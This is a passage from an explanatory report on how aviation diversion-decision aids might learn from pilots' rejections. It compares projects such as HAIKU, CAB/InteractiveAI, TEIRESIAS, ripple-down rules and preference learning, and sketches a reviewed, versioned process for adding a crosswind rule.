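| This operator's profile | What this captain sees on later flights | Until the captain resets it | The captain, within airline rules |
| The shared knowledge base | Every crew's ranking | Until the next edit | A reviewer at the manufacturer or airline |

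How widely a change should apply depends on the reason for it. If the captain avoids Toulouse because the passenger has recovered and there is no hurry, the change should apply only to this request. If the captain wants to see crosswind at the top of every table, that preference belongs in the captain's profile. The effect of a jammed rudder is the same whoever is flying, so it belongs in the shared knowledge base. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pilots' edits to the criteria affected only the diversion in progress.

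### HAIKU: recomputing routes for a stated intention

Some disagreements can be resolved by changing a priority, without adding new knowledge. The cockpit assistant from HAIKU, the project behind the Alicante tower display, handles these by letting the pilot state an intention. It helps a crew change route or divert in bad weather. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes intentions as high-level ideas that pilot and machine share, which should make decisions better and faster.

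Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, tested mock-ups in which the pilot ranks three intentions on a triangle: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which means sparing the pilot's mental capacity. The assistant then proposes routes and scores each one against all three. Every route must meet the safety requirements, which appear as a grey bar fixed at 100 per cent.

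The Level 1B version of the assistant offered three routes that did the most for the first intention. The 2A version offered only one route when the threat was minor. The 2B version offered two, called "least negative impact" and "best compromise". For example, suppose two routes each raise passenger comfort by 40 points, but one takes 20 points from each of the other intentions and the other takes 35 points from profitability alone. The first has the "least negative impact" because it spreads the loss evenly. The "best compromise" might be a third route that raises comfort by only 20 points but lowers the other intentions by just 5 points in total.

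Six airline pilots talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich with each version. On average, they rated all three versions as useful and preferred the one with three routes. They decided fastest with the 2A version, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted its single route just because it was offered. The pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability but found their own cognitive comfort hard to judge. This is a problem because the system scores routes on cognitive comfort, and a pilot cannot dispute a score without knowing what it measures.

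The captain also can't express the objection to Toulouse as an intention. None of the three intentions concerns crosswind, and the fixed safety bar gives the pilot no way to report that the safety calculation omits something. Stating an intention changes the request, but correcting the knowledge behind the options needs a different mechanism.

### The Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant

The French Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant project (CAB) set out to build that mechanism. IRT SystemX, a technology research institute, ran it for four years from July 2020 with the aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation, the telecoms company Orange, the grid operator RTE and the railway company SNCF. "Bidirectional" means that the assistant and the operator learn from each other. IRT SystemX's *Providing support in augmented decision making for complex steering systems* describes an AI that would learn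 continuously from incoming data and the operator's decisions. It would also estimate the operator's profile and mental workload, and adapt the information it displayed.

These were ambitions when the project began. IRT SystemX's press release announcing it, *SystemX lance le projet Cockpit et Assistant Bidirectionnel (CAB)* (2020), lists two-way learning, representing knowledge, and adapting recommendations to junior or senior operators among the scientific obstacles. RTE wanted an assistant that would adapt to the operator's expertise and to how critical the situation was, and help one shift hand over to the next.

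Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, explain how the team designed one assistant for all four companies. They first agreed on common words. A grid overload, an engine failure, a passenger taken ill on a train and a failed computer application all became "events", and whatever the operator did about them became a "solution". The assistant has ten modules, and four of them form a path from an operator's decision to a later recommendation:

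1. The recommendation module, which uses machine learning, offers several solutions when the operator asks for help. The operator can compare them and apply one, or propose a different solution.
2. The history module saves the event, the data, and what the operator and the assistant did.
3. The "capitalization" module identifies new knowledge and saves it.
4. The learning module trains the recommendation algorithms further.

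If the captain asked such an assistant for airports and then proposed Bordeaux, the history would be a good record of the rejected recommendation, the captain's alternative and the circumstances, but it would lack the captain's reason. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues list interactions that include choosing, comparing and applying recommendations, but no question about why the operator preferred something else. They also do not say how the capitalization module distinguishes new knowledge from a one-off choice, or whether anyone approves what it saves.

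### What InteractiveAI offers and what the project tested

The team tested CAB mostly in workshops, where operators from each field discussed their work, checked scenarios for realism, and commented on sketches and then clickable mock-ups of the screen. Their comments led the team to change the design, for instance by splitting the function "recommend" into recommending a procedure and recommending a solution. But the team had worked on only one of twelve scenarios, managing an event, and had not yet evaluated the final prototype. Workshops can establish that operators want to propose their own solutions, but they can't establish that the assistant gives better advice after operators have done so.

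The project's main product is InteractiveAI, an open-source platform on which a company can build its own assistant by customising the interface and plugging in AI modules. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) reports eight scientific papers and four transfers of the technology, to RTE, Orange and two other European organisations. These figures are evidence that others want to use the platform, but they don't measure whether an assistant built on it has learned anything useful from an operator.

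InteractiveAI is also the basis for AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had written protocols for using the platform to assess workload, trust and user experience, but it gives no results from users. A test of learning would also need to count errors before and after an update, both in cases like the one the operator corrected and in unrelated cases that the update should not have affected.

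Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI4REALNET's design, which treats collecting the operator's feedback and learning from the operator's actions as separate functions. The distinction is useful because a captain's decision to fly to Bordeaux does not reveal the reason for it. Their framework also has a regulatory officer check the final decision against standards. A changed rule affects future decisions, so the change itself needs a check too. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, want a grid assistant to learn continuously from operators, but say that real examples of people and AI learning from each other are still limited.

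*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) cites one of the few examples, in which robots carry loads with a human partner. Over time the partner got better at the task, the robot adapted to that partner, and together they completed more of the work. Adapting to one person makes sense there because the two always work together. A diversion involves two pilots, and if each had a profile that affected the ranking, they could see the same airports in different orders, as happened with DLR's unsynchronised tablets. A captain also couldn't justify Bordeaux by saying that the aid had learned to favour the kind of airport that captain prefers. A profile is therefore better suited to adjusting how much detail appears than which airport comes first.

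### TEIRESIAS: tracing a conclusion to a rule

Researchers had a method for correcting a knowledge base long before these projects. Randall Davis developed TEIRESIAS at Stanford in the 1970s to help doctors correct MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. Davis (1979) describes the method in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. In outline:

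1. The expert points out a conclusion that is wrong or missing.
2. The program shows the rules that produced the conclusion, and the expert says whether each is correct.
3. If a rule is correct, the fault must lie in one of its conditions. The program moves back to the rules that established that condition and repeats the question, until it reaches a wrong rule, a missing rule or a wrong input.
4. The expert states the correction in English. The program translates it into a rule and paraphrases it for the expert to approve.
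5. The program compares the new rule with existing rules on the same subject. If most of them mention a factor that the new one omits, it asks whether to add that factor.
6. It runs the case again to see whether the conclusion is now right.

The trace for the captain's objection starts at the time rule, which put Toulouse above Bordeaux because Toulouse is 4 minutes closer. The captain accepts that rule as long as both airports are safe. The program then shows that it labelled Toulouse "safe" because the stop margin is at least 300 m. The captain can now see that the label wrongly leaves out crosswind. In step 5, the program might find that most crosswind rules also mention the state of the runway, and prompt the captain to say whether the limit is lower on a wet one.

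The expert can use the trace to find where the knowledge base needs changing, but can still make the wrong change. Labelling Toulouse "degraded" would put Bordeaux first but leave Toulouse above Agen, so the new rule has to remove Toulouse from the list. An expert who reran the case would notice the mistake only by looking beyond the first airport.

*PFAgent* (2026) presents a partly similar tool for grid engineers, an assistant that writes code for power-flow studies, which calculate how electricity flows through a network. Its interface shows errors and their root causes, offers repairs, and logs the user's feedback to update the agent. Unlike a captain landing a plane, an engineer can repeat a faulty study after the repair.

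### Ripple-down rules: an exception with its case attached

TEIRESIAS requires experts to judge a rule in general terms, which they may find difficult. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, Compton and Jansen (1990) drew a different lesson from maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney. They found that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on which alternative they are arguing against. Miller's survey makes the same point about contrastive explanations, but here it applies to getting knowledge into a system instead of out of it.

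With ripple-down rules, an expert corrects the knowledge base by adding exceptions to rules instead of rewriting them. The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called its cornerstone case. When a rule gives a wrong answer in a new case, the program lists the differences between the two cases. The expert picks the differences that matter, and the program uses them as the conditions of an exception to that rule. The exception cannot change the answer for the cornerstone case, because at least one of its conditions is false there. PEIRS, a later system for interpreting laboratory tests, grew to about 2,000 such rules, which a pathologist added without help from a programmer.

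Suppose the time rule's cornerstone case is a flight with a sick passenger, no faults, and 10 knots of crosswind at the closer airport. The captain's flight instead has a jammed rudder and 18 knots of crosswind there. The captain selects both differences, and the rule becomes "prefer the shorter flight, unless the rudder is jammed and the crosswind at the closer airport is above the limit, in which case prefer the other airport". As a result, Bordeaux now ranks above Toulouse.

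But the exception applies only to the time rule. The safety rule still ranks Toulouse above Agen, so the new ranking is Bordeaux, Toulouse, Agen. If Bordeaux closed, the aid would recommend Toulouse, where the aircraft cannot land. Later crews could add an exception to the safety rule after it failed. Correcting a rule after it fails may be acceptable when a pathologist reads every report before it goes out, but for a limit like this one, the designers should put the correction ahead of all the ranking rules.

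### What a preference learner does with the same rejection

Newer methods often learn from people's choices rather than from explicit rules. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which people explore and compare a model's outputs, then select, rank or rate them. The interface turns these judgements into preference data, which developers use to train the model further. CORDIS reports that the AI4REALNET project includes work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, and on interactive optimisation for dividing up airspace.

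A common way to learn from a single choice uses the difference between two scores. If s_B and s_T are the scores of Bordeaux and Toulouse, the model takes the probability that a pilot prefers Bordeaux to be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s_T − s_B))

When the pilot does choose Bordeaux, the program adjusts the weights w to make that choice more probable:

new w = w + η(1 − P)(v_B − v_T)

v_B and v_T are the values for Bordeaux and Toulouse on each criterion, and η sets the step size. Suppose the weighted sum gives stop margin a weight of 0.40 and the other three criteria 0.20 each, which puts Toulouse first by less than 0.01. With η = 0.1, the captain's choice raises the weight of crosswind to 0.24, and Bordeaux moves into first place.

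The same step lowers the weight of flight time to 0.18 and of stop margin to 0.39 because Toulouse is better on those criteria, though the captain objected to neither. The new weights would also apply to aircraft with working rudders. If Toulouse were 16 minutes away instead of 20, it would rank first again, even with the same crosswind and jammed rudder. Raising the weight of crosswind makes it matter more in the ranking but does not set a limit that rules out 18 knots.

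This method is better suited to trade-offs. If dozens of captains accepted an extra four minutes for ten knots less crosswind, with no fault or limit involved, their choices would be good evidence for setting the weights. The program therefore has to ask the operator which kind of disagreement it is before learning from it, because there is no other way to find out.

### From "not Toulouse" to a reviewed rule

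An aid could combine the useful parts of these methods. None of the projects above describes the whole procedure, so this is a sketch:

1. The captain rejects Toulouse. The aid removes it at once and puts Bordeaux first and Agen second, because the captain needs a new ranking before any discussion.
2. The aid asks for the reason. Crosswind is the only criterion on which Toulouse is worse than Bordeaux, so the screen needs just two buttons, "18 kt crosswind" and "something else". The captain presses the first.
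3. The aid asks whether this applies to every flight or results from a fault, and shows the current faults. The captain selects the rudder.
4. The aid drafts a condition: "If the rudder is jammed, remove airports with too much crosswind."
5. After landing, a computer on the ground reruns stored cases with the draft and sends the results to a reviewer.

The captain accepted 8 knots and rejected 18, so any limit in between would fit those answers. The reviewer has to take the 15-knot limit from the manufacturer's procedure. If the aid has that procedure on board, it can also apply the limit during the flight and rule out another airport with 17 knots.

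Rerunning the cases shows what else the edit does. In these invented cases, cases 2 to 4 each compare airports that differ only in flight time and crosswind:

| Stored case | First place now | If crosswind above 15 kt always excludes | If it excludes only with a jammed rudder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sick passenger, no fault, the three airports | Toulouse | Bordeaux | Toulouse |
| 2. Jammed rudder, 12 kt at the nearest airport | Nearest | Nearest | Nearest |
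| 3. Jammed rudder, 16 kt at the nearest, 9 kt at the next | Nearest | Next | Next |
| 4. Jammed rudder, over 15 kt everywhere | Nearest | None | None |

Case 1 shows why step 3 matters. If the condition left out the rudder, an edit made for one captain's problem would divert healthy aircraft away from Toulouse. In case 3, the edit changes the stored answer, which was wrong. A reviewer who rejected every edit that changed an old result would preserve old mistakes. The draft has a gap in case 4, where the crew would get an empty list. The reviewer could use the fallback in DLR's EIAAA, which suggests the lowest-risk airports.

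Stored cases can easily miss a rare problem. If an edit makes the ranking worse in one diversion out of 100, a library of 100 random cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. With 300 cases, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Few real diversions involve a jammed rudder, so the library would also need simulated cases, especially near the threshold, at 14, 15 and 16 knots, both with and without the fault. The reviewer should also compare every pair of airports to look for cycles in the ranking, since two sensible rules can together produce one.

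### Rejections without reasons

Many captains will not press a button to explain why they rejected a recommendation, because they may be too busy or their reason may not be on the screen. Some of the pilots who tried the HARVIS assistant passed over its first choice for a familiar airport with a maintenance hangar. A captain might also reject an airport because air traffic control refused the aircraft, which would not reflect the captain's preferences. The aid should still follow the rejection for the current flight, and someone can ask about it afterwards. If nobody finds a reason, the case should go in a file for reviewers and should not change any weight in the ranking.

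The reasons people give after a decision can be tidier than their real ones. One captain told Soll and colleagues that pilots use FORDEC mainly to justify a decision. A reviewer can therefore compare the explanation with the recorded data. If a captain says he rejected Toulouse because of the rudder fault, but he rejected it before the fault occurred, the fault was not the reason. The limit may still be worth adding to the knowledge base.

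Acceptance is also unreliable evidence that a recommendation was good. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most pilots who were given only recommendations accepted Hanover when Hamburg closed, without considering the traffic. A program that counted each acceptance as approval would have recommended Hanover more strongly to the next crew.

### When captains disagree

Two captains may give opposite feedback about the same airport because their circumstances differed. One landed at Toulouse in 18 knots of wind and the other refused to, but only the second had a jammed rudder. Comparing the two cases, as in ripple-down rules, reveals the condition missing from the knowledge base and resolves the conflict.

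Other disagreements are about values. Suppose one airport has full medical services and another, ten minutes closer, has none. One captain would accept up to 16 extra minutes for full services, and another only 8. If the aid averaged their limits, it would use 12 minutes and always choose the airport with full services. The second captain's view would have no effect on this choice, and neither captain proposed the limit the aid uses. The airline's medical advisers could instead set a limit and give their reasons, or the aid could leave the two airports unranked and show the trade-off. Either way, a captain could explain the basis for the choice to an investigator.

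Feedback can also carry prejudice. Pilots in the Casablanca scenario reported that some colleagues were biased against African airports. If those colleagues rejected Casablanca often enough, a preference learner would lower its score, perhaps through some harmless-looking property that African airports in the data happen to share. The aid would then stop recommending Casablanca, fewer crews would land there, and there would be fewer good experiences to correct the score. The bias of a few captains would also affect every crew that used the aid.

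A written rule makes this easier to catch, because a reviewer would have to explicitly approve "avoid airports in Africa". Reviewers can require each reason to be based on a property another crew could check, such as the runway, the weather or the hospital. They can also test a learned model by changing only the airport's name and country. If the ranking changes, the model has learned something it should not use.

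### Why the edit waits until after landing

An aid that rewrote its own rules in flight would help the captain little. Removing Toulouse and applying the 15-knot limit only change the current request, so they take effect immediately without any learning. The lasting edit to the rules benefits the next crew, so it can wait for a review.

The main reason to delay changes to the knowledge base is approval. Test results apply to the version tested, so an aid that changes after every flight soon becomes one that nobody has tested. Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers learned models that developers freeze before approval. If each aircraft learned separately, two aircraft in the same fleet could also rank the same airports differently on the same night, and an investigator would have to reconstruct what each had learned. With numbered versions, the flight record only needs to include the version number.

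Airlines already replace the navigation data in their aircraft on a fixed 28-day cycle, and a new crosswind rule could go out the same way, with a note telling pilots what has changed. Pilots need the note because they use what they remember about the aid to interpret its rankings. Similarly, TenneT gives its grid operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of new ones every day.

A monthly cycle is too slow for correcting a dangerous mistake. If the aid recommends airports where an aircraft with a jammed rudder cannot land, every crew needs to know that day. The airline can send a warning to its pilots, or switch off recommendations for that fault and show only the plain table until the reviewer has approved the rule.
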